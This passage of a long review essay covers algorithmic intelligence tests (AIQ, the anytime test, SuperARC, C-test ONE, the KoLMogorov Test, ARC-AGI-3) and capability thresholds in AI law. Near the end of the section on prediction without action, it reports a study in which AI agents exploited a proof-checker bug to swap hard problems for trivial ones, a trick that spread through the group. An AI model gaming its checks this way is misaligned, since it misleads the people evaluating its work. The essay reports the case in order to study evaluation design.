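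In a sample of 200,000 usable programs from the test, a significant share had 20 symbols or more, so the shortest programs alone didn't determine the score. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than 5 symbols uninteresting, while many environments with 30-symbol programs looked incomprehensible to them.

The main evidence that AIQ measures intelligence is that the agents Legg and Veness expected to be more intelligent scored higher. They admit that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is "correct", but their result does rule out one kind of failure, an arbitrary ordering of the agents. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar agents, whose order nobody can predict in advance.

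### Later studies of AIQ

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments. The scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the original results well, but those of MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of possible observations again made no qualitative difference. Changing the number of possible actions had some effect, contrary to the original report.

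Vadinský considered the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and thought its environments might not yet be complex enough. If an agent has adjustable settings, the tester also has to search extensively for the best ones before the agent's score means much, and this search can inflate the score. If 20 settings are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will on average look almost 2 points better than it is, unless the tester checks it on new programs. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský nevertheless called AIQ the most suitable candidate at the time for a practical intelligence test of artificial systems.

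In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two deep reinforcement learning methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which train neural networks by reward. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum AIQ as classical Q-learning. With little training, the differences were large. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG, although this also depended on how many steps each took between updates.

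Vadinský and Zeman take these findings as a sign that AIQ is useful, because the results agree with earlier research on how quickly the methods learn. The equal maximum scores are less encouraging. Q-learning dates from 1989, and researchers developed the newer methods for much larger problems. If AIQ can't distinguish the methods once they have trained for long enough, its environments may be too small for the newer methods' advantages to matter, as Vadinský worried in 2018.

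### How many programs does a test need?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee about sampling error that doesn't depend on how the results are distributed. If each result lies between 0 and 1 and the *N* draws are independent, then

P(the estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 · e^(−2Nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so *N* must be at least ln(40)/(2ε²). An error of 0.01 requires 18,445 programs, and an error of 0.001 requires about 1.84 million. AIQ's scale is 200 points wide, so an error of 0.01 is 2 points. With the 10,000 programs that Legg and Veness used, the error is at most about 2.7 points at the same confidence level.

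The inequality allows for the worst case, and results usually vary less. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the normal approximation used for opinion polls requires only about 1,540 programs for an error of 0.01, and variance reduction can lower that number further. But these smaller numbers depend on an estimate of how much the results vary, which could be too low if a few rare programs give extreme results.

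The time required also depends on the agent. Running 18,445 programs for 100,000 cycles each requires 1.8 billion actions. An agent that takes one second per action would need 58 years, or about 5,800 years for an error of 0.001, unless the tester ran many copies at once.

The calculation also accounts only for random sampling error. It leaves out any bias from the choice of language, the step limit or the length of the trials, and it assumes that the agent starts each program afresh. A small sampling error also doesn't mean that the sample includes difficult tasks. In the earlier example with three environments, chess had a weight of 1/4096, so it would come up four or five times in 18,445 draws. With a more realistic 1,000-bit program, it would never come up, and playing chess perfectly would not raise an agent's score. A later section discusses what sampling error means for a system close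 to a legal cutoff.

### A test that adapts to the subject

A person who takes 4 seconds per action would need more than 230 years to get through those 18,445 programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed their "anytime" test for subjects of any speed and ability, including people and animals. A tester can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which should improve the longer the test runs.

Plain sampling wastes much of the time available. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, point out that an environment with a complexity of one bit would come up in half of all draws. The tester also doesn't know in advance how hard the environments should be, or how long this subject needs in each one. Choosing the level separately for every subject would make the scores hard to compare. The anytime test therefore adjusts it automatically,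 using the same rule for everyone:

1. Start at complexity level 1, with a time slot of one microsecond.
2. Pick an environment at about the current level that the subject hasn't seen. If there are none left, raise the level by 1.
3. Let the subject interact with it until the time slot ends, and record the average reward *r*, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply the level by 1 + *r*/2, so that success raises it and failure lowers it.
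5. Make the time slot 50% longer and go back to step 2.
6. When the test stops, report the average of all the values of *r*.

The difficulty levels are values of Ktmax, the version of Levin complexity that takes into account the time of an environment's slowest response. Psychologists also use computerised adaptive tests, but they estimate each question's difficulty from the results of earlier test-takers. Here the difficulty is calculated from a formula, so it doesn't depend on a population.

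The test uses only environments in which acting at random earns 0 on average and the subject's actions can always affect its rewards. A random agent therefore has an expected score of 0 however fast it acts.

The final score doesn't explicitly include complexity, but it reflects the level that the subject reached. A subject that earns the same reward in each of 12 environments must earn about 0.42 in each to climb from level 1 to level 10, and about 0.94 to reach level 100. A subject can therefore achieve a high average over a long test only if it also succeeds at high levels.

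Two other rules make the test harder to cheat. If a tiny failure were enough to lower the level, an agent could alternate between scoring 1 on an easy environment and −0.01 on the next, and keep an average of about 0.5 without leaving the easy levels. Under the rule in step 4, a reward of 1 raises the level by half, and bringing it back down takes a reward of −2/3, so the same trick averages only 1/6. The other rule limits how much an agent can gain by stopping after a lucky start. If it makes 10 moves in the first half of its time slot and then does nothing, only its first 5 rewards count, and if it stops after one quick move, no rewards count.

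Speed strongly affects the score in a short test. A 20-minute test covers 49 environments, but a person who needs 4 seconds per action can act only in the last 11. An average reward of 0.5 in those 11 would give a final score of 0.11. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed counts for more in a short test, and they let testers who know something about the subject start with longer slots.

Each time slot is longer than the last, so the test covers very few environments. A 20-minute test that starts with a 4-second slot completes only 12, and doubling its length adds only one or two more. Even if the 12 results were independent and lay between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would still allow an error of nearly 0.8 at 95% confidence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe leave open how long a good assessment of a human or an ape would take. A useful version of the test would probably have to stop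 lengthening the slots once they suited the subject.

### Twenty people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a machine the same test, a prototype based on this theory but with a simpler design and without the adaptive part. They tested a standard Q-learning program and 20 people aged 20 to 50, who were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

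The environments were small networks of cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved from cell to cell, each repeating a fixed sequence of actions, and left positive and negative rewards behind them. The subject could see the whole network but had to work out which character was which and where Good would go next. Each test had seven environments, each with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 moves, and 350 moves in total. At an estimated 4 seconds per move, the test took a little over 20 minutes.

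People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have revealed the answer. Q-learning received the contents of the cells as data. The researchers generated 20 tests and gave each test to one person and to Q-learning.

| | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 |

Random moves would average 0, so both people and Q-learning did much better than chance. The difference between them was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead, so people could be slightly better on average, but a large human advantage is unlikely in this test.

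Q-learning and people both also earned less reward in more complex environments. The researchers estimated an environment's complexity from the compressed length of the pattern that Good and Evil followed. This estimate had a correlation with reward of −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for people, so it accounted for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's results and 7% in people's.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the similar scores as evidence against their own test. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought a test that gave it a similar score to university staff was failing to measure the difference between them. They concluded that a test can work for humans and machines separately but fail to measure both on one scale. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) later wrote in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that the prototype might still be universal, in the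 sense that any subject could take it, but that it did not measure intelligence properly.

A universal test was meant to avoid treating humans as the standard, yet the researchers rejected its result partly because humans didn't win. They had good independent reasons, since people can do a vast number of things that Q-learning can't. But if researchers correct a test whenever it contradicts such judgements, they can't cite its agreement with those judgements as evidence that it works. The "sensible" order of the agents in AIQ raises a milder version of the same problem.

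### What went wrong?

Some features of the experiment favoured Q-learning over people. The researchers tried 400 combinations of settings for the algorithm, in 1,000 sessions each, and used the best. They could also reset it between environments, whereas people carried over expectations from the previous one. The environments had no noise and few possible situations, which suits an algorithm that stores a value for each situation in a table. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues added in 2012 that people couldn't apply what they learned in one exercise to the next, even though they should be better at this than a simple learning algorithm.

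However, harder tests might not have helped people, who found some of the more complex patterns very difficult. Longer tests could have increased Q-learning's lead, since it usually needs many interactions to reach its best performance.

Legg and Veness offered another explanation. They suspected that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. They also objected that the prototype differs greatly from the Legg-Hutter measure because it draws small networks with random connections instead of programs in a universal language. The objection is fair, and it weakens the result as evidence against that measure. But it doesn't show that people would do better on AIQ, where many of the longer programs looked incomprehensible even to the test's creators. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that people might do no better than some learning algorithms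 on their measure.

A human score also depends partly on how well the interface is designed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a universal test as one task with many possible interfaces, none of which may add or hide information. They expect people to score much better with the coloured squares than with the same information as a string of characters.

### The missing social environments

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the weighting was the deeper problem. The universal distribution gives high probability to very simple patterns, and they argued that it makes rich interaction practically impossible, even in environments with high Kolmogorov complexity. They wanted to give more weight to environments that respond to the subject, build on earlier knowledge or require social skills.

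*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) focuses on social skills. In the prototype, the agents Good and Evil repeated their moves whatever the subject did. In the original design, random programs in a universal language would have controlled them, but such programs are usually so simple that social behaviour would hardly ever appear. A random program could be a skilled negotiator, but its code would be so long that no practical sample would include it. Much of what people are good at, such as guessing intentions or forming alliances, would therefore hardly affect the score.

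The difficulty of a game depends on how strong the opponent is, so a tester who chooses other agents by hand must know how intelligent they are before using them to measure intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution to avoid this circularity. It starts with environments and agents drawn at random, with simple ones the most likely. The agents interact, and those that earn little reward are more likely to die and be replaced. Over many generations, the population should become more capable and the environments more socially demanding.

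Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say this process appears intractable. They suggest approximating it by testing how intelligent existing AI programs are, then adding those programs to the environments. In their experiments, competing agents that land on the same cell split its reward, while cooperating agents pool their rewards within their team.

Under these rules, an agent's score depends on which other agents are in the environment. An agent that finds a reward of 1 keeps all of it if the others are slow, but only half if an equally good rival arrives at the same moment. Legg and Hutter had rejected IQ because it scores a person relative to a population, and a social test also scores an agent this way. Its scores would stay comparable over time only if testers kept the same set of opponents, and a fixed set would eventually be too weak to challenge the best agents.

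## Algorithmic tests applied to language models

Researchers have also used algorithmic information theory to design tests for language models. In most of these tests, the tester shows the model a sequence and checks whether it can find a rule or a short program that generates it. The model receives no rewards and takes no actions that affect its environment. Unlike the agents in the AIQ experiments, which began each environment knowing nothing, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before the test.

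### A learner or a trained model

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. It should therefore be compared with a network architecture together with its training procedure, not with the trained model that a company releases. A fair evaluation would average the learner's score over its whole lifetime, including the mistakes it makes while learning.

The Legg-Hutter formula can still score a released model. A model with fixed weights produces some response to any history, so it is a policy, and no policy scores higher than AIXI on AIXI's own reference machine. On a particular benchmark, though, a trained model can easily outscore AIXI. A model trained on an encyclopedia can name the capital of Mongolia, while AIXI, starting with no data, has to guess. That result doesn't show which of them learns better. A fair comparison would require giving AIXI the same training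 data first. Genewein and colleagues allow that a specialised method might beat AIXI on a narrow set of tasks even then, but AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the tasks become more general.

Nobody can run AIXI, so testers can only compare learners with each other. They could start each architecture with random weights in every environment, let it train there, and count all the rewards. Vadinský and Zeman did roughly this when they ran two neural-network methods on AIQ. But a language model tested this way would not be pretrained, so its score would give little information about the model people use. Testing the released model avoids this problem, but the score then depends on both the model's ability to learn and the data its developer collected.

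A released model can also learn during a test without changing its weights, because its answers depend on its context, the text it can currently use. Some tests allow more of this learning than others.

### How SuperARC estimates complexity

*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, presents a test of trained models, intended to measure progress towards superintelligence. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They assume that a system comprehends a sequence if it can compress the sequence into a simpler program, because such a program can also predict what comes next. Scoring an answer requires estimating the Kolmogorov complexity of short strings.

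The coding theorem method (CTM) estimates a string's complexity by running a very large number of tiny programs and recording how often each string comes out. Simple strings come out more often, so a string printed by a fraction 2⁻¹² of the programs has an estimated complexity of about 12 bits. For programs this small, researchers know the longest time that any halting program can run, so they can stop any program that runs longer.

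CTM works only for short strings. The block decomposition method (BDM) cuts a longer string into blocks and looks up the CTM value of each different block in a table:

BDM(x) = the sum, over the different blocks in *x*, of (CTM value of the block) + log₂(number of times it occurs)

If a string consists of eight copies of a block with a CTM value of 12 bits, its BDM value is 12 + 3 = 15 bits, whereas adding the eight CTM values would give 96 bits.

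Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that block size can change which of two sequences counts as more complex, and that BDM can miss patterns that span more than one block. Over long distances, BDM behaves like Shannon entropy, a statistical measure based on how often each block occurs, so it would probably miss the pattern in the digits of π, as file compressors do. The researchers reply that language models already fail on short sequences, where the estimates are most accurate.

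### Sequences and tasks

The test sequences are either integer or binary. The researchers sorted the integer sequences into three levels by their CTM and BDM values. Sequences at the lowest level have patterns that people easily recognise, those at the middle level come from longer recursive formulas, and those at the highest level look random. The binary sequences are either random or "climbers", which are much longer than other strings of about the same estimated complexity. A long string of the form 010101… is a climber.

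In the prediction task, three time-series models had to predict the last digit of each binary sequence. On climbers, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, which is no better than guessing. On random sequences, all three did about as well as guessing, as expected.

Other tasks required general-purpose chatbots to write a formula or Python script, or several different ones, that reproduced an integer sequence. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. ChatGPT also wrote programs in seven languages, and most of its correct programs just printed the sequence. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made no difference.

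### The scoring formula and the results

The headline score comes from a test called SuperARC-seq, in which each model had to give a formula for each of 100 short binary sequences. The researchers sorted the answers into four classes and calculated

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of answers that were correct and not trivial, ρ₂ the share that were correct but only listed the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ the share that were correct but only printed the sequence. Wrong answers earn nothing.

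Each δ gives credit for compression. For each answer, the complexity of the sequence is divided by the complexity of the formula. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of that ratio is always below 1, and δ is the harmonic mean of these values over the answers in that class. A formula as complex as its sequence has a ratio of 1 and a δ of tanh(1), or 0.762. A model that copied every sequence would therefore score about 0.008, and one that always listed positions could not score above 0.1.

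| Model | Non-trivial | Positions of the 1s | Copies | Wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI/BDM/CTM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-Mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude-3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| o1-Preview | 0% | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0.012 |
| Gemini, Cursor-Small, ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
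| Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0.004 |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.001 |
| 15 others, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude-4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

The researchers normalise the complexities in the ratio by scaling each one between the lowest and highest values possible for an object of that size. They do this to reduce the influence of size, but compressing something largely means making it smaller. Taken literally, the rule would give a correct formula a higher δ if a long row of identical, irrelevant symbols were added to it, because the padding would lower its normalised complexity.

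### Do newer models get worse?

ChatGPT-4.5 scored 0.042, while ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-5.2 scored 0. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that new versions often regress, even as they improve on tests designed around human abilities. King's College London reported more cautiously in its press release for the preprint, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), that newer versions "occasionally performed worse".

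The scores are poor evidence of a decline in reasoning. ChatGPT-4.5 earned all its points by listing the positions of the 1s, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe as "no abstraction and comprehension at all". ChatGPT-5 could have scored 0.008 by copying, but all 100 of its answers were wrong. ChatGPT-4o also got everything wrong, while ChatGPT-4o-Mini, a smaller model of the same generation, copied all 100 sequences correctly. The larger model could very likely copy a short string too. It may have tried to find a real formula and failed, or there may have been a problem with the prompt or the marking, and the score would be the same in each case.

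Only seven of the 2,800 answers from the 28 language models were both correct and non-trivial, six from Claude-3.5 and one from Llama-4-Scout. That is too few to establish a trend in the ability the test is supposed to measure. The scores were stable when the researchers resampled the 100 sequences, which shows that the choice of sequences had little effect, but not that another prompt would have given similar results.

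The text and the table also disagree. The text describes Grok as an exception to the decline, but Grok-3 scored 0.001 and Grok-4 scored 0. It says that five named models gave several incorrect formulas and that the rest mostly printed the sequence, but 15 models in the table gave no correct answers.

The headline score leaves out integer sequences, on which the models did much better. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute the better results to memorised sequences and consider binary strings a fairer test. Memorisation probably helps with sequences as famous as the Fibonacci numbers. But each term of an integer sequence also rules out more hypotheses than a 0 or a 1 does, so some of the difference could come from real pattern-finding.

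The newest OpenAI model in the table is ChatGPT-5.2. The table omits GPT-5.4 Pro, whose release Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, dates to 5 March 2026, two months before the journal accepted the paper. It also omits GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September.

### The method at the top of the table

The top row of the table is theoretical, while the other rows are measured results. Nobody can run AIXI, and the paper says only that CTM and BDM "would achieve" perfect scores, "by design". CTM and BDM helped to classify the sequences as simple or complex, BDM measures how well an answer compresses, and CTM's table of small programs would supply the winning answers. A language model that had memorised CTM's table could do equally well, although the paper criticises language models for relying on memory. In the paper's defence, CTM's table comes from running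 small programs systematically rather than from collecting well-known sequences.

Even so, a perfect score is hard to interpret. If the 100 sequences include random ones, some have no program much simpler than themselves. Those should have a ratio of about 1 and a δ of about 0.762, which would make an average of 1.000 impossible.

All four researchers list Oxford Immune Algorithmics among their affiliations. Hector Zenil, the senior author, founded the company, which King's College London describes as applying superintelligence to healthcare. The paper declares no competing interests, but it recommends combining language models with symbolic methods such as CTM and BDM, so the researchers have a stake in the approach that their test ranks first. Independent researchers could settle many of these doubts by rerunning the test with several prompts, current models and a different estimate of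 complexity.

### A language model as the reference machine

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) criticises SuperARC for accepting sequences with more than one good continuation. For example, a, b, b, c, c continues with c if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, but with d if a appears once and every later letter twice. Hernández-Orallo's own competing test, the C-test from the 1990s, admits a series only if all the rules of nearly minimal length agree on the next term. The objection matters for SuperARC's prediction task but not for its headline score, which requires only a formula that reproduces the digits shown.

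He also objects that SuperARC treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. His new test, C-test ONE, makes that knowledge part of the reference machine, which is a small language model. Its programs are prompts in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of producing a continuation *s* after seeing the terms *t* is a form of Levin complexity:

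Kt(s|t) = the minimum, over all prompts *p* that make the model produce *s*, of (cost of *p* in bits) + log₂(number of tokens processed)

A token is a word or part of a word. Its information content in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it after *t* and the earlier part of the prompt, so a token with a probability of 1/8 contains 3 bits. If all 100,000 or so tokens in a typical vocabulary were equally likely, each would contain about 17 bits. The model continues 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 correctly without a prompt, so the prompt's information content is 0 bits.

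The tester generates the series from a rule, and so knows the answer without solving the problem. Hernández-Orallo used this method to create problems too hard for any current model to solve. Using a reference model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), he reports a range of about 190 bits in which he can certify problems that are beyond the strongest of the twelve models he tested.

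Success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The sample of twelve models is small, but this result contrasts with SuperARC's claim that algorithmic ability and benchmark scores have diverged. Both tests are based on program length, but a major difference is whether knowledge of human culture counts.

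Using a language model as the reference machine is a practical version of measuring complexity relative to an encyclopedia. Someone still has to choose the model, and a subject trained on similar text may have an advantage. The difficulty values are only upper bounds, so a problem rated at 190 bits may be much easier if a shorter rule exists.

### The KoLMogorov Test

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asks models for the shortest Python program that prints a given sequence of data. This turns the search for upper bounds on K into a test. Each answer is simple to check by running the program, which fails if it doesn't reproduce the data exactly within five seconds.

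One example is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits. A program that generates it takes 320 bits, 181 of which list an irregular stretch of numbers. The rest describes regular stretches, such as the numbers from 110 in steps of 3, and joins the pieces together. The compressor gzip can't shorten the sequence because it detects repetition, not arithmetic patterns.

The main experiments used 128-byte samples of audio, Wikipedia text and human DNA, as well as synthetic sequences generated by random programs. Yoran and colleagues wrote these programs in a small language they designed, which isn't universal because it lacks recursion. They reported accuracy, the percentage of sequences that a model reproduced, and "precision", the size of its correct programs divided by the size of the gzipped data. A precision below 1 means that the programs were smaller than the gzipped data. Each cell gives the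 accuracy followed by the precision.

| Data | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, 16-bit | 35.6%, 1.66 | 69.5%, 1.34 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 15.0%, 1.66 | 36.4%, 1.43 |
| Audio, main features only | 29.6%, 1.58 | 83.8%, 1.33 |
| DNA | 24.8%, 2.06 | 50.3%, 1.73 |
| Text | 6.5%, 3.17 | 54.2%, 1.94 |
| Synthetic | 33.3%, 2.18 | 44.7%, 1.65 |

Even the correct programs were larger than the gzipped data. In a sample Yoran and colleagues examined, over 95% of the correct programs for natural data just repeated the input, compared with 20% for synthetic data. Most errors came from misusing an operation, such as repeating a character the wrong number of times. Asking Llama to reason step by step changed little, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o.

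GPT-4o reproduced about 59% of the natural samples on average, mostly by copying, so its zero on SuperARC can hardly mean that it could not copy a short binary string.

Yoran and colleagues also trained their own SeqCoder models on up to a million pairs of programs and sequences. The larger model solved 92.5% of the synthetic problems with a precision of 0.56, but almost none of the natural ones. It had learned one family of programs very well, so a test using only synthetic data would have made it look far better than GPT-4o at finding patterns. A model could specialise in the same way for a test that draws its environments from a known distribution, as AIQ does.

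The figures for GPT-4o and Llama describe models released in 2024. As of 30 June 2026, the online leaderboard for *The KoLMogorov-Test* listed only models from the original paper, so the results don't show what current models can do. Yoran and colleagues argue that the test can't saturate, since testers can always use longer sequences, and that nobody can game its metric. Longer sequences give more room for compression, but the shortest program for natural data remains unknown, so a score shows whether one system compresses better than another but not how close either is to the shortest program.

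Instead of asking a model to write a program, a test can look for the patterns it has found by reading the probabilities it gives to each possible next symbol. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compares these probabilities with a weighting that favours short descriptions, over a class of 177,591 small programs. Many of the programs print the same thing, so they produce only 3,945 different behaviours over 40 symbols. The method avoids the problem of models that give trivial formulas, but it leaves out any probability that the model puts on symbols outside the test, which for one model was as much as 83% of the total.

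### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million, Chollet's measure ranks the first higher. The Legg-Hutter measure accounts for learning speed only through the rewards that a slow learner misses.

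In simplified form, a system's score on a task is

(generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the full measure averages such scores over many tasks and ways of training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the shortest program for the training examples doesn't already supply. Prior knowledge is the share that the system has before training, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. With invented values of 0.5 for difficulty and 0.2 for prior knowledge, a system with 0.2 of experience scores 1.25, and one with 0.8 scores 0.5.

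All three quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute the score exactly, and it also depends on the choice of reference machine. A language model's training data count as prior knowledge if the system being tested is the released model, and as experience if it is the training procedure. In either case, the tester would also have to work out how much of each solution the training data contained.

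The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests avoid this calculation. In the original version, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that people share, such as counting and recognising objects. Hernández-Orallo objects that the test itself does not use Chollet's formulas, because people designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by human performance. He also notes that several versions have saturated.

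ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of interactive environments that resemble simple video games. The system being tested receives no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. This interactive format is much closer to the Legg-Hutter setting than any of the sequence tests are.

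To play, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it each state of the game, passes on its actions and determines how much of the earlier play stays in its context. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which isn't tailored to any developer's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Such features typically shorten or summarise a long history so that the model can keep using it. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models from different companies.

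The two results are consistent because the foundation tested two different agents that shared a model. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the agent is everything that turns observations into actions, including the harness, so neither score describes the model alone. A model with fixed weights can learn about a new game only through its context, so a harness that manages the context affects how well it learns. The lower score allows a fairer comparison between models, while the higher one shows what this model can do with better memory management.

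### Prediction without action

SuperARC, C-test ONE and the KoLMogorov Test measure abilities related to how AIXI predicts. They do not test the choice of actions that lead to reward, which is also what a badly chosen reference machine harms most.

In the game that rewards alternating between two buttons, for example, a model could easily find the rule from a complete record of presses and rewards. An agent that has only pressed the left button has no such record and must decide whether to risk losing reward by trying something else. Sequence tests don't measure how well a system makes that decision.

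Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe prediction as a form of planning. Their method runs several candidate programs forward and discards those that do not match the next digit. But the system cannot change that digit, so it has nothing to plan. They accept that a system could excel at SuperARC or ARC-AGI without any goal-directed behaviour.

| Test | Main ability measured | Actions affect what comes next | Reward | Basis of difficulty or weight |
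|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperARC-seq | Finding a formula for a given string | No | None | CTM and BDM estimates |
| C-test ONE | Continuing a series | No | None | Levin complexity relative to a language model |
| KoLMogorov Test | Writing a short program for given data | No | None | Size of the compressed data |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Exploring a new game and reaching its goal | Yes | Progress through the game | Human performance |
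| Legg-Hutter measure | Earning reward in any computable environment | Yes | A number at every step | Kolmogorov complexity |

ARC-AGI-3 restores interaction and a form of reward, but it uses a small set of human-designed environments and does not weight them by program length. A high score is evidence of quick learning in games of that kind. Extending this conclusion to all computable environments would require an argument that the games are representative, and the sequence tests need a similar argument for their strings.

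Genewein and colleagues consider the design of a finite, practical benchmark of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem. Their candidate methods for generating new tests automatically include large-scale compression, environments with rewards, and contests between agents. A capable agent may find a way to earn rewards that the tester didn't intend. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A compression test offers fewer opportunities for such exploits, because anyone can check whether a program prints exactly the right data and count its bits.

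## Thresholds in AI law and proposals to measure capability

A test can rank AI systems well enough for researchers but be of little use to a regulator, who has to decide whether each system is above or below a threshold and defend that decision in court. Most numerical thresholds in AI law are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Two studies from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre propose measuring capability instead, and Epoch AI already publishes a single capability score for each of many models.

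### What a legal threshold must do

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law. A definition should not include cases that need no regulation or exclude cases that need it. It should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Practicability and flexibility are only good drafting practice, but some of the other requirements come from higher-ranking law. Under the American vagueness doctrine, for example, a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it means.

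Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider a narrower problem, which is how to pick out potentially dangerous general-purpose models early. They want a measure that a regulator can apply before a model's release and verify from outside the company, and that developers can't easily get around. Together, the two papers suggest six demands on a threshold for AI:

1. It should track the risk, so that most dangerous systems fall above it and most harmless ones below.
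2. It should be precise enough that two competent people classify the same system the same way.
3. A developer should be able to measure it before the duty begins. A duty to protect a model during training achieves nothing if nobody can apply the threshold until training ends.
4. An outsider should be able to check the developer's figure.
5. Getting below it should mean giving up the dangerous ability, not just changing the paperwork or the test result.
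6. It should stay valid as technology changes, or someone should have the power to update it.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post from 2025, criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, because nobody could prove that a system met this definition until it was too late to enforce the ban. The lawyer wants legislators to name measurable precursors instead, such as the ability to replicate autonomously or acquire resources at scale. The proposal is modelled on arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km.

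Those figures support the argument less well than they seem to. Nuclear inspectors use the two weights to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement, so none of them is a treaty ban. They are also physical quantities, and an inspector with access can weigh plutonium, whereas the ability to deceive people has no unit. The post is more convincing when it predicts that, without a good definition, policymakers will fall back on limits on compute and company lawyers will then look for gaps, as they do with tax law.

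Schuett is fairly optimistic about laws that name one specific capability, such as physically interacting with the environment. He considers such definitions precise, practicable and flexible, although they cover harmless systems such as vending machines as well as industrial robots. He is much more doubtful about generality, the defining feature of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he expects any definition of it to be too vague for law. He suggests regulating capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". These capabilities also need careful definitions, because every learning algorithm improves with experience and so meets this one if it is read literally, including the Q-learning program that scored about as well as university staff in the 2011 experiment.

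### What current laws use

The EU's AI Act sets two thresholds for models. A model meets the first, and counts as general-purpose, if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must document it and publish a summary of its training data. A general-purpose model meets the second if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It then counts as posing a systemic risk, so its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

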